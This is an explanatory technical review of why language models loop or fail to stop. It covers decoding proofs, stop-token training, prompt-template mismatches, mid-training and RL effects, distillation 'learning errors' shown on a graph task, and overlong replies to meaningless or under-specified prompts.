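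In practice, the probability of stopping is close to zero in the middle of a sentence and higher where a text could plausibly end, so whether an output stops depends more on the number of plausible endings than on the number of tokens. A 20-token sentence that repeats for 8,192 tokens ends 409 times. With a 1% chance of stopping each time, only 1.6% of such loops would reach the 8,192-token limit. If repetition lowers that chance to 0.01%, 96% would.

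### Early proofs about endless text

In *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020) showed mathematically that the decoding method can make a model trained only on finite texts write an endless one, even if the model itself is not at fault.

If a network's internal values stay within fixed bounds, as they do in many common designs, its probability of stopping at each step never falls below some positive constant $\xi$. If tokens are sampled from the full distribution, the probability that the output is still unfinished after $t$ steps is then at most $(1-\xi)^t$. This bound shrinks to zero as $t$ grows, so the output eventually ends with probability 1.

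Most decoding methods choose from only some of the tokens at each step. Greedy decoding keeps only the most probable token, top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable, and top-p sampling keeps a set that varies in size. Beam search develops several partial texts in parallel, but it also keeps only the most probable continuations. Welleck and colleagues constructed a small network that always gives the stop token the lowest score in the vocabulary. Text sampled from its full distribution still ends, but a method that discards even the least probable token will never stop.

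This proves that endless text is possible but not that it is common, so they also measured how often models fail to stop. They trained recurrent networks, an older design than the transformers behind today's chatbots, on sentences from Wikipedia. The networks then continued texts from their first ten tokens, with a limit of 1,500 tokens, more than ten times the length of the longest training sequence. With full sampling, every continuation ended within the limit. With greedy decoding, 12.35% did not end for a simple network and 1.53% for an LSTM, a more advanced one. The problem was worse in a 117-million-parameter GPT-2, a transformer, which they fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. Under greedy decoding, 37.91% of its continuations reached a limit of 500 tokens.

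One of their remedies keeps the stop token among the candidates in top-k and top-p sampling. This guarantees an ending, although the text can still repeat before it gets there. It doesn't help greedy decoding, so they also designed a "self-terminating" model with a different output layer:

$$p_t(\text{stop}) = 1 - \prod_{s=1}^{t}(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma_s$$

Here $\sigma_s$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes at step $s$, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that the developer chooses. Every new factor is below 1, so the stop probability rises at every step. Once it passes one half, the stop token is the most probable token and greedy decoding chooses it. For $\varepsilon = 0.0025$, the value used with GPT-2, this happens by token 277.

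The self-terminating GPT-2 always stopped within the limit, but it became worse at predicting text. Its perplexity rose from 20.92 to 27.25.

Choi, Cho and Lee (2022), in *A Non-Monotonic Self-Terminating Language Model*, suspected that the cost came from forcing the stop probability to rise. Suppose the training data contains both "I am a boy" and "I am a boy, and you are a girl." A good model gives the stop token a substantial probability after "boy" and a much lower one after the comma. A self-terminating model can't make that second adjustment. Choi and colleagues therefore let the stop probability move freely above a slowly rising floor:

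$$p_t(\text{stop}) = \sigma_t + (1-\sigma_t)\big(1-(1-\varepsilon)^t\big)$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.00001$, a GPT-2 model of this kind had a perplexity of 20.69, compared with 20.72 for the ordinary model and 21.16 for a self-terminating model with the same $\varepsilon$. The model was still guaranteed to end eventually, but the guarantee had little practical value at this setting because the floor takes about 69,000 tokens to reach one half, and GPT-2 can handle only 1,024. Under greedy decoding, about 23% of continuations still ran past 1,000 tokens, compared with 27% for the ordinary model, and the figures varied by 8 to 10 percentage points between training runs. The new design made the trade-off milder, but raising $\varepsilon$ to 0.0005 still increased perplexity to 21.63 while cutting the share of these long continuations to 7%.

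Sampling from the two most probable tokens at each step was a much simpler change, and it worked better in the same experiments. Every continuation that Choi and colleagues sampled this way from the ordinary GPT-2 ended within 1,000 tokens. This suggests that the stop token was often a close second in probability, so greedy decoding did not select it. Later chat models have generally kept the ordinary output layer and learned from examples when to stop.

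### Why favouring probable text can produce more loops

A decoding method can make unfinished responses more common even if it keeps every token available. Zhang and colleagues showed this with power sampling, which favours responses that are probable as a whole. It aims to produce each complete response $y$ with probability proportional to $p(y)^{\alpha}$, where $p(y)$ is the model's probability for $y$ and $\alpha = 4$ in these tests. It approximates this by writing the response in 16 blocks and proposing ten rounds of revisions to each, using a rule that tends to keep the more probable version.

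This method nearly doubled the share of Qwen3-4B-Base's AIME responses that ended in repetition, from 6.7% with sampling at temperature 0.6 to 13.1%. Sampling at that temperature already favours probable text to some extent, so 6.7% isn't the rate for the model's unaltered distribution.

Zhang and colleagues did not test why repetition increased, but the likely reason is that looping text has a high probability. Suppose each token in a 20-token cycle has probability 0.999, while each token in a fresh 20-token passage has probability 0.6. The cycle is about 27,000 times as probable as that particular passage. Raising both probabilities to the fourth power makes the cycle about $5 \times 10^{17}$ times as probable. Many different fresh passages are possible, which adds to their combined probability, but the fourth power shrinks this advantage because it lowers the probability of each passage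 far more than that of the cycle.

Power sampling raised accuracy from 71.10% to 73.45% on MATH-500, a set of mostly easier mathematics problems, but left it at 10.00% on the AIME exams from 2022 to 2024. On the 2025 exam, accuracy rose from 9.58% to 13.75%, but plain greedy decoding reached 13.33%. Favoring a base model's most probable text is therefore an unreliable way to get a finished solution when the solution has to be long.

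This model also runs on in only a minority of its responses. In Zhang and colleagues' main experiment, its responses averaged 3,248 tokens under ordinary sampling, well below the 8,192-token limit.

### What a base model learns about endings

Decoding depends on the stop probabilities a model learned in training, and a base model has learned to predict the stop token between documents, not after answers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how a base model continues its prompt until it produces that token or fills its context window.

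*Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) gives examples of what it calls "completion traps". One prompt was a request for a creative solution to the problems of a student with a job and a heavy course load. Llama-3.1-8B Base continued with another question about what the student should do. Gemma-3-12B Base wrote a note about partial credit and how the solution would be judged. Both are plausible next lines of an exam paper, but neither answers the request.

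The same tendency to match the kind of document a prompt resembles can also make a base model stop too soon. Coding prompts that ended with the marker that closes a code block often produced empty responses. The researchers suspected that the models treated the marker as the end of a document, and they removed the marker before testing.

A model can also lose the ability to stop while its other abilities improve. In *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, further pre-training left the stop token out of the training objective, and scores rose on nearly every test. The exception was BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, where the score fell by 47% to 25.14. Including the stop token again, with the same data, raised the score to 66.44, higher than before the further training. This suggests that the score had fallen because the model failed to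 stop, not because it reasoned less well.

This is strong evidence that training a model to predict the stop token matters, because the objective changed while the data stayed the same. It also shows that a stopping problem can be mistaken for weak reasoning.

### When the prompt format doesn't fit the model

Instruction tuning teaches a model the markers in a chat template, which show who is speaking and where each turn ends. A base model may have seen these markers too rarely to learn what they mean or when to produce them. If the software stops generation only at the end-of-turn marker, the model may never produce that marker and so keep generating.

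*Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights* (2026) describes a clear case in Nemotron-LD-8B-Base, a diffusion language model, which fills in many positions of a text over several passes. Its training had given no signal about the turn markers, so it couldn't detect where the user's turn ended. It wrote the speaker labels as ordinary text and repeated them. The researchers therefore tested it on the plain text of each problem, with the end token from its own settings.

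Even finished models use different tokens to stop. *Beyond Token Alignment* (2026) presents a method for training a student model with feedback from a teacher that has a different vocabulary, which requires matching their stop tokens. GLM-Z1 uses an end-of-text token, while Kimi-K2.7-Code uses an end-of-turn marker, although its vocabulary also contains an end-of-sequence token. The method treats these tokens as the same event. If a response reaches the length limit, the method adds no stop token, so a cut-off is not treated as a deliberate ending.

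A milder mismatch appears in Qwen3-4B-Base, which Zhang and colleagues tested with a chat template. The template had already opened the assistant's turn, yet in 42.8% of responses the model's most probable first token was "Assistant", which continued the template instead of answering. When they forced the model to begin with "Alright", the usual first word of its counterpart trained with reinforcement learning, AIME accuracy rose from 10.00% to 13.23%, which suggests that the first word can change what kind of text the model writes.

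In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared prompt formats more systematically. They gave several base models 500 mathematics questions, using the bare question, a Qwen chat template, and the template from DeepSeek's R1 work, which describes a conversation between a user and an assistant who thinks before answering. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether each response answered the question or merely continued the text.

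The best format depended on the model. The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often with the R1 template, and DeepSeek-V3-Base had the lowest answering rate when given only the question. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models did best with no template and answered 100% of the questions. The table gives the average accuracy of two Qwen2.5 models on five mathematics tests, with greedy decoding and a limit of 3,000 tokens.

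| Prompt format | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Four worked examples, then the question | 19.7 | 23.8 |
| R1 template | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen chat template | 24.2 | 26.5 |
| Question only | 33.1 | 38.2 |

These scores show that an unsuitable template can hide nearly all of a model's ability, but they don't separate responses that ran on from those that were wrong or put the answer where the grader couldn't find it. Liu and colleagues add that reinforcement learning with a mismatched template may first have to rebuild reasoning ability that the template has disrupted.

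They suggest the Qwen results arose because Alibaba trained these models on questions joined directly to their answers. Alibaba reports using question-and-answer data from chat models in pre-training, but the format is a guess. If the guess is right, Qwen's base models learned to answer questions, and perhaps to stop after the answer, before any instruction tuning.

### How mid-training changes what happens in reinforcement learning

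The difference between Qwen and Llama grows as training continues. *OctoThinker* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) ran the same reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-3B-Base and Llama-3.2-3B-Base, using GRPO, about 8,000 mathematics problems, 16 rollouts per problem and a limit of 4,096 tokens. The prompt was the word "Question", the problem, and the word "Answer".

Qwen's responses grew steadily longer, and its accuracy improved on both easy and hard tests. Llama's average response length rose sharply to the 4,096-token limit. Its responses typically began with an empty box for the final answer, then repeated themselves until the limit cut them off. Llama's accuracy barely improved, and it fell on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

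Wang and colleagues tracked the lengths of correct responses, so a response could apparently earn credit without ever stopping. A reward that checks only the answer does little to train a model to stop after finding it.

To test whether the difference came from earlier training, they mid-trained Llama on various kinds of text and repeated the reinforcement learning. Each run in the table used 20 billion tokens of mid-training. "Web text" in the lower rows means MegaMath-Web-Pro, a collection of mathematical web pages.

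| Mid-training data | Accuracy after reinforcement learning | Response length during reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | little gain, some losses | rose to the 4,096-token limit |
| FineMath-4plus web pages | marginal gain | rose quickly to the limit |
| MegaMath-Web-Pro web pages | large gain | no runaway growth reported |
| Web text and short worked answers | no better than web text alone | less smooth growth |
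| The same with 1% instruction data | better after 200 steps | smoother growth |
| Web text and long reasoning | large gain, then sudden drops | sharp increases |
| The same with 1% instruction data | better after 150 steps, then a decline | still rose rapidly |

The two collections of web pages both contain mathematics but produced very different results. After mid-training on FineMath-4plus, Llama still opened with an empty box and then repeated the word "Solution" in statement after statement. Wang and colleagues attribute the contrast to data quality. They compared entire collections, so it is unclear whether the important difference was the mathematics, the page layout or how the documents ended.

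Long reasoning examples produced larger gains than short worked answers, but they also made later training unstable, with abrupt increases in response length and drops in accuracy. These examples made up about a tenth of the mixture and came from OpenR1-Math-220K, a collection of long worked solutions with frequent checking and backtracking. A small amount of instruction data stabilized the model trained on short answers but not the one trained on long reasoning.

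Two changes to the reinforcement learning itself helped. A more explicit prompt, which introduced a conversation with an assistant and required a boxed answer, made response length grow more gradually, although accuracy still declined late in training. Adding a length limit that rose in stages worked better. The limit was 2,048 tokens for the first 200 steps, 4,096 until step 320 and 8,192 until step 400. Length then grew steadily, and accuracy kept improving through all 400 steps. The prompt and the limit, as well as the mid-training data, therefore influenced whether response length grew out of control.

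Wang and colleagues scaled up the approach, training on 200 billion tokens drawn mostly from web text and then on 20 billion tokens of a mixture that included worked reasoning. After reinforcement learning, the 3-billion-parameter version trained on long reasoning performed about as well as Qwen2.5-3B. Its responses were longer than the other versions' but stayed within a controlled range. Llama's original failure therefore did not come from a fixed limit of its size or design.

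### Mid-training before instruction tuning

A commercial model usually goes through instruction tuning between mid-training and reinforcement learning, which may erase differences in how well mid-trained models stop. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) examines which differences remain after that step. The NVIDIA team published a mid-training recipe for models that write software with tools. Most of the data is code repositories and proposed code changes in their natural formats, and only a tenth is agentic traces, which are records of a model working through a task with tools.

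Those traces use the chat template used later, which gives the model early practice with the format, and the model learns to predict only the assistant's turns. To avoid teaching bad habits, the team also discarded 8,935 traces, about 1%, from an early version of the collection, including 6,960 unfinished runs and 1,959 that failed after repeated loops.

Singhal and colleagues compared a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model with and without 100 billion tokens of mid-training. Both versions received identical instruction tuning and then 20 steps of reinforcement learning on the same prompts. With mid-training, format violations fell from 0.34% of rollouts to 0.03%. Average length fell from about 5,300 tokens to 4,600, and average reward rose from 0.295 to 0.308.

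Format violations fell sharply in relative terms, but the fall is only partly about stopping. A violation meant malformed thinking tags or a stray stop token, neither of which is a failure to stop. The share of truncated rollouts measures running on more directly, and it fell only from 0.073% to 0.056%, or from roughly 60 to 46 of the about 82,000 rollouts in each run. With a single run of each version, this difference could easily be due to chance. Both rates are tiny compared with those of the base models described above, which suggests that instruction tuning had already taught both versions to finish.

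A separate comparison found a clearer difference on long tasks. It measured how often attempts at SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, failed by filling the 256,000-token context window. After 500 billion tokens of mid-training and the same instruction tuning, that share fell from 4.1% to 0.6%. The window also holds the output of every tool the model calls, so the improvement may come as much from working more efficiently as from stopping at the right point.

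## Why models trained on long reasoning loop on hard or unfamiliar prompts

Instruction tuning teaches most models to finish their answers, but training on long chains of reasoning can bring loops back. Pipis and colleagues compared instruction-tuned models with reasoning models from the same families on AIME problems. In most of the Qwen and Phi-4 comparisons, the instruction-tuned model hardly looped, while the reasoning model looped often. Two small instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, already looped noticeably, and their reasoning counterparts looped more.

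### Loops in nine reasoning models

The main study, which Pipis and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, covers nine open reasoning models. Each model answered the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, giving 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1. The researchers used no decoding penalty and counted loops with the strict 30-gram rule described earlier.

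All nine models looped at temperature 0, and smaller models usually looped more than larger ones of the same kind. Among the three Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its reasoning model R1, the share of responses that looped fell from 76% at 1.5 billion parameters to 49% at 7 billion and 37% at 32 billion. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of responses, and its teacher, QwQ-32B, looped in 4%.

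How often a model loops evidently depends on how it learned to reason as well as on its size. QwQ-32B and the largest distilled Qwen model have the same number of parameters, yet one loops about nine times as often as the other. OpenThinker3-1.5B loops less than a distilled model more than twenty times its size.

The most informative result is that OpenThinker3-1.5B loops far more often than its teacher. A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities exactly would loop as often as the teacher under the same decoding method, so OpenThinker3-1.5B's probabilities must differ from its teacher's in ways that increase looping. Pipis and colleagues call these differences "errors in learning". Their argument is sound, but it doesn't show what the errors are.

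Most models looped more often on harder problems. The researchers ranked the 15 problems of each exam by a model's accuracy at temperature 0.8 and compared the five hardest with the five easiest. At temperature 0, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to the hard problems and 13% of those to the easy ones. Hard problems also tend to need longer responses, so difficulty may not account for the whole gap. The Phi-4 reasoning models showed the opposite pattern because they often looped after finding the answer.

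The results about size and distillation also held outside mathematics. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult questions in biology, physics and chemistry, smaller models looped more than larger ones, and distilled students looped far more than their teacher.

### Handing the student's text to the teacher

To see where a student goes wrong, Pipis and colleagues cut off two of OpenThinker3-1.5B's looping responses and had its teacher, QwQ-32B, continue them. They cut the first, the one about pairing letters into sorted two-letter words, just as its final loop began. Under greedy decoding, all five of the student's new continuations looped again, while none of the teacher's five did. The teacher's continuations covered most of the ideas needed for a solution, but some missed a case and got the wrong answer.

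The second problem asks how many eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once are divisible by 22. The student correctly worked out that the four digits in odd positions must add up to 18, as must the four in even positions. It then set aside the last digit but still required the other three even-position digits to add up to 18. That would make the last digit 0, which isn't available. The student noted the contradiction and started again, but made the same mistake and reached the same contradiction about five more times. It later got out of this loop but entered another, listing the same sets of three digits repeatedly.

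The researchers also sampled 50 continuations from each model at higher temperatures and used GPT-5 to judge how many made real progress, such as finding a key idea or correcting the mistake.

| Where the response was cut | Student, T = 0.7 | Teacher, T = 0.7 | Student, T = 1.0 | Teacher, T = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter pairs, start of the final loop | 1 of 50 | 34 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
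| Divisibility by 22, first contradiction | 19 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 21 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| Divisibility by 22, final loop | 10 of 50 | 34 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 42 of 50 |

The student was much less likely to take a useful step, even with random sampling. In the last row, however, all five of the teacher's greedy continuations got stuck in the same loop as the student's. The text before that point already contained many repetitions and failed restarts, and a context this confused may be enough to trap a model that would have avoided the loop by itself. The teacher may also have learning errors of its own. Two responses are too few to show why the teacher looped or how common either pattern is.

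### Why a student can come to prefer the easy step

Pipis and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of how a student model could learn to repeat earlier steps when its teacher would move on. Suppose that at some point in a solution, the teacher takes the next logical step with probability $1-p$ and restates something already established with probability $p$. Restating is easy to imitate because the words are already in the text. The right next step is harder because it depends on the details of the problem, and the student may not be able to identify which of several plausible steps fits.

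To make this precise, suppose there are $n$ equally common kinds of situation, each with its own correct step $a_i$. In every situation the teacher also takes the easy step $a_0$ with probability $p$. A student that can't tell the situations apart has to use the same probabilities $q_0, q_1, \dots, q_n$ in all of them. Next-token training then minimises the average loss

$$L = -p\log q_0 - \frac{1-p}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log q_i$$

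where the probabilities must add up to 1. At the minimum, moving a little probability from one step to another can't reduce the loss, which requires

$$\frac{p}{q_0} = \frac{(1-p)/n}{q_i} \quad \text{for every } i$$

Both the numerators and the denominators add up to 1 across all the steps, so each ratio equals 1. The student therefore learns

$$q_0 = p, \qquad q_i = \frac{1-p}{n}$$

The student gives the easy step, going back, the right probability and divides the rest evenly among the forward steps it can't tell apart. When the easy step has probability $p = 0.3$ and there are $n = 5$ forward steps, the teacher goes forward with probability 0.7, so greedy decoding from the teacher always goes forward. The student gives each forward step a probability of only 0.14, so greedy decoding from the student always goes back. If going back leads to the same decision again, the student loops. Pipis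 and colleagues call this "risk aversion", although the student is only matching averages in its training data.

The easy step is the most likely choice whenever $n$ is greater than $(1-p)/p$. If the teacher goes back 30% of the time, three indistinguishable steps are enough, and if it goes back 5% of the time, it takes twenty. This may explain why instruction-tuned models loop less, since their training examples contain few restatements and restarts.

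The result applies less neatly to real text, because a step in an argument is usually many tokens long and greedy decoding chooses one token at a time. If all five forward steps begin with "So", their probabilities add up to 0.7 for that word, and greedy decoding writes it. The student still has to choose among the five steps later in the sentence, but it has already avoided an immediate restatement. The account works best when the possible steps begin with different tokens.

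### A graph task in which every step can be checked

Pipis and colleagues built an artificial task that meets these conditions by adapting a path-finding puzzle that Bachmann and Nagarajan introduced in 2024. Each puzzle is a star-shaped graph in which a start node leads to a central node, the root. Several separate paths lead outwards from the root, and one of them ends at the goal. The model receives the start, the goal and a shuffled list of connections, and must write the sequence of nodes it visits. Node labels change from puzzle to puzzle, so the model can't memorise a route.

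The only hard decision is at the root, where the model must pick the path that leads to the goal. Every later step has only one way forward. Bachmann and Nagarajan found that transformers trained by next-token prediction learn the later steps quickly but fail to learn the first, where they spread their probability roughly evenly over the paths.

Pipis and colleagues trained an 85-million-parameter transformer on two million random walks that imitate a chain of thought with restarts. At each node, the walk moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3. A model that learned these probabilities exactly would go straight to the goal under greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely move.

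With five long paths, the trained model instead moved repeatedly between the start and the root. At temperature 0, it reached the goal less than 20% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. With five shorter paths, which made the choice at the root easier to learn, the same kind of model solved nearly every puzzle and did not loop at temperature 0. This matches the finding that real models loop more on hard problems.

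A second experiment varied the size of the model, using the shorter paths and a larger set of node labels. Under greedy decoding, a 12-layer model never returned from the root to the start. A two-layer model with 14 million parameters returned 10 times per puzzle on average, and a one-layer model with 7 million parameters returned 53 times. The smaller models also overestimated the probability of going back, which the formula above doesn't predict. With every walk weighted equally, the one-layer model gave the return step an average probability of 0.53 at the root and the two-layer model gave it 0.36, compared with 0.3 in the training data. The researchers suspect that networks learn common, simple actions too strongly before they learn difficult ones, but they did not test this explanation.

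The two experiments were therefore difficult for different reasons. The two smaller networks lacked the capacity for a puzzle that the 12-layer model could solve. On the long paths, the 12-layer model could have represented the solution but didn't learn it during training. A larger model would help only with the lack of capacity.

The same explanation could apply to models trained with reinforcement learning, even though they have no separate teacher. This training favours a model's most successful attempts, so the model in effect imitates a somewhat better version of itself. Pipis and colleagues suggest this possibility but did not test it on the graphs.

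### Small errors that recur

A model can also loop when no step is hard to learn. In another version of the task, the training walks chose a path at random from the root, followed it to the end, and returned to the root if the path was wrong. With five paths, a perfect learner gives each a probability of 0.2 at every visit to the root.

The trained model came very close to this. In one set of measurements, the path it later chose most often had an average probability of about 0.21. But the small error tended to favour the same path at each visit, and greedy decoding always picks the most probable path, however small its lead. The model therefore kept returning to paths it had already found to be wrong. The student's repeated mistake in the divisibility problem looks similar, although the teacher strongly preferred the correct step there.

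Pipis and colleagues then changed the training walks to slightly favour new paths. After a walk visited a path, the probability of choosing it again fell by a fixed margin, which was divided equally among the unvisited paths. With a margin of 0.1, the first path's probability falls from 0.2 to 0.1 after one visit, and each of the other four rises to 0.225. The resulting gap of 0.125 is much larger than the model's typical error of about 0.01. The model no longer looped under greedy decoding, and it solved every puzzle without trying any path twice.

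This is direct evidence that training data can prevent a loop by showing the learner that an attempt is less worth repeating after it fails. Such data was easy to produce for the graph because every repeated path was obvious. It is harder to produce for a real chain of thought, where two attempts can be the same in substance but worded differently, and where repeating a calculation is sometimes right.

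The two kinds of error can also combine. In a graph with ten paths, the training walks chose the correct path half the time and each of four wrong ones 12.5% of the time. Suppose the student model can't tell any of the paths apart at first. After it tries one of the four wrong paths, it can recognise that path from the text so far, and it learns to give it the 12.5% seen in training. It must divide the remaining 87.5% among the nine paths it still can't tell apart, which gives each about 9.7%. The path that just failed is therefore the most probable single choice. The trained model's behaviour largely matched this reasoning. Under greedy decoding, it visited its most-visited path almost 17 times per puzzle and solved 15% of the puzzles, compared with 79.8% at temperature 1.

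### How a few looping examples strengthen a loop

The graph task can also be used to test where self-reinforcement comes from. In the basic version, the model's probability of returning to the start did not rise as it looped. This probability stayed roughly constant when the training data included extra exploration, and generally drifted down when it didn't. In both of the OpenThinker3-1.5B responses described above, by contrast, the probability of the top token rose towards 1 once the final loop had begun.

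Pipis and colleagues reproduced this rise by replacing one training walk in a thousand with a walk that only alternated between the start and the root. So few examples barely affected the model's choices early in a puzzle. But after several returns to the root, the text resembled a looping example much more than an ordinary walk, and the probability of another return approached 1. At temperature 0.2, without exploration, the average number of returns rose from 6.2 to 33.5, and accuracy fell from 19.8% to 10.0%.

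The version with small recurring errors needed more looping examples, one in a hundred. With that many, the average probability of the most visited path rose from 0.21 at the first visit to 0.80 at the tenth. But when the researchers added the same examples to training data with the 0.1 margin, the model still solved every puzzle without a repeat. The looping examples strengthened loops that had already started but did not cause them in a model that otherwise avoided them.

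This makes it plausible that occasional repetitive documents in pre-training data teach language models to continue loops, but it doesn't prove that such documents are necessary. Xu and colleagues found strong self-reinforcement in a model trained on text with hardly any loops, and a general tendency to copy could also make a model continue loops.

The larger uncertainty is how well the graphs represent reasoning. In a graph, a researcher can list every possible step, identify the correct one and find its exact probability. Nobody can yet do this for a mathematical argument, where the same idea can be expressed in many ways. The experiments show that these learning errors can cause loops, but the evidence that they do so in published models comes from differences between models and from two closely studied responses.

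### What temperature fixes and what it leaves

Many developers recommend running their reasoning models at a fairly high temperature to avoid loops, and looping declined in all nine models as temperature rose. The example with five indistinguishable steps shows why raising the temperature only partly helps. The table gives the probabilities that different temperatures produce from the learned values of 0.3 and 0.14.

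| Temperature | Student goes back | Student takes the correct step | Perfect learner takes the correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 2% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 10% | 84% |
| 1.0 | 30% | 14% | 70% |

Raising the temperature makes the student go back less often, so it no longer gets trapped. But the student still hasn't learned which step is correct, so it mostly takes one of the four wrong steps instead. Even at an extremely high temperature, where all six choices become equally likely, it would take the correct one only 17% of the time.

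The result is wasted text. In one version of the graph task, the training walks sometimes explored wrong paths, so a learner could try one, fail and start again. At temperature 1, the trained model needed 67.4 tokens on average, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. A rough calculation explains much of the difference. The training walks took the correct path from the root half the time and had a 34% chance of completing it without a restart, so about one visit to the root in six led to the goal. A learner that splits its forward probability evenly among the paths succeeds on about one visit in 21.

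When the only errors were small and recurring, as in the task with random choices, high temperature almost fully fixed the problem, and the model's walks were nearly as short as a perfect learner's. Real student models behave more like the first case. At high temperatures, the OpenThinker3 models rarely looped, but their responses were still considerably longer than those of their teacher, QwQ-32B.

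These figures come from a corrected version of the paper, in which the problem looks less serious. An earlier version reported an average length of 105.5 tokens, more than four times that of a perfect learner; the corrected ratio is 2.7. The earlier version also reported that the margin weakened loops without removing them, and that the full-size model overestimated the probability of going back. In the corrected version, a margin of 0.1 removes greedy loops, and overestimation appears in the smaller models and early in training. The corrections therefore strengthen the case for improving the training data and reduce the estimated extra length from relying on temperature.

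### Prompts that contain no request

AIME problems are hard, but they closely resemble the problems reasoning models train on. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) tested prompts very unlike these problems, using strings of characters from many scripts that contain no clear request. A sensible response would be to say that the text is unreadable and ask what the user wants.

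They generated the strings randomly. A language model represents each token as a point in a high-dimensional space. For each prompt, they picked 40 random points in the space of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, and took the token nearest to each. They then estimated how often such a prompt led to a response of at least 20,000 tokens under greedy decoding.

When very long responses were common, 200 prompts were enough to measure their rate. When they were rarer, the 100 prompts with the longest responses were selected from an initial set of 1,000, then varied to find prompts with responses at least as long, until there were 1,000 again. Each new set represents the top tenth of the previous one by response length, so if 18% of prompts in the second set produce responses over 20,000 tokens, the estimated rate for the original distribution is 1.8%.

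| Model | Estimated share of prompts leading to 20,000 tokens or more |
|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 9.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 7.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.8% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 1.6% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 0.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.4% |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B | 0.1% |

Reasoning models have both the three highest rates and the three lowest, with the two instruction-tuned models, Mistral and OLMo, in between. This failure can therefore occur without training on long reasoning, and such training does not always make it common.

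Responses that failed to stop within 20,000 tokens usually had no natural end. When Eshra and colleagues raised the threshold from 20,000 to 100,000 tokens for the distilled Llama model, the share of responses reaching it fell only from 16.0% to 11.5%. For Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, the estimate rose from 0.9% to 1.5%. The true share can't rise for the same prompts, because any response that reaches 100,000 tokens has already passed 20,000, so the small estimates are evidently imprecise.

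Many of the responses identified the right reply but kept going. Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 wrote that it should ask for clarification, then that the user might expect an answer, and continued for another 19,498 tokens. Qwen3.5-9B drafted a polite request for clarification and labelled it final. It then shortened the request, added "How can I help?", labelled it final again, and repeated this cycle until it reached the limit. In another response, it considered, one at a time, whether to mention more than 370 things it could write, including stories, poems, dragons and unicorns.

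Some loops occurred outside the reasoning text. In one Nemotron-3.5 response, the reasoning ended with a plan to make a short request for clarification. After closing the thinking section, the model began listing the symbols in the prompt and repeated one of them for most of the next 17,000 tokens. Mistral, which has no separate reasoning stage, generated both sides of a new conversation about American history. Eshra and colleagues chose these responses as illustrations, so the examples don't show how common each pattern is.

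Two commercial models also produced overlong responses under their providers' ordinary sampling settings. GPT-5.4, at maximum reasoning effort, reached 20,000 tokens on an estimated 1.3% of prompts. In nearly all of these responses, hidden reasoning used the whole budget, so the user would have seen no text. The estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high effort was 0.03%, but its provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the original prompts, so the two estimates are not directly comparable.

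Distribution shift may contribute to looping, since a model may not have learned how to handle prompts unlike those in training, but results from Eshra and colleagues suggest that strangeness alone is a poor predictor. They did not measure how unusual their strings were for any model. When they generated strings from Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2's own token space instead, the share of responses passing 20,000 tokens rose from 0.9% to 54.5%. A simpler random method using the same token space produced equally meaningless strings, but the median response was only 592 tokens. Particular tokens may matter more than the lack of meaning. The researchers warn that their percentages describe an artificial set of prompts and do not estimate how often users encounter the problem.

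### Questions with missing information

Users are more likely to send a question that makes sense but leaves out necessary information. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) calls such questions under-specified because the information given does not support a unique valid answer. The model should then abstain, which can mean saying that the question has no definite answer or asking for the missing fact.

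Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, built nearly 1,000 questions that lacked information needed to answer them. Some were formulas with undefined variables. Others combined the story from one arithmetic problem with the question from another, or were solvable problems with a necessary number removed. When asked only "What is the value of a?", DeepSeek-R1 wrote thousands of tokens and answered 2.

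The clearest comparison uses 582 GSM8K problems, each with and without one necessary number. The table shows average response length for each version and how often the model abstained when the number was missing.

| Model | Type | Tokens, complete question | Tokens, number missing | Abstained when number missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | instruction-tuned | 246 | 219 | 44.0% |
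| GPT-4o | instruction-tuned | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| o1 | reasoning | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| o3-mini | reasoning | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | reasoning | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | distilled student | 519 | 2,302 | 24.6% |

The reasoning models and the distilled student wrote two to four times as much when the number was missing, while the instruction-tuned models wrote slightly less. Apart from o1, the models that wrote more also abstained less. These average lengths are far below the truncation limits, so they mostly show wasted reasoning and not a complete failure to stop.

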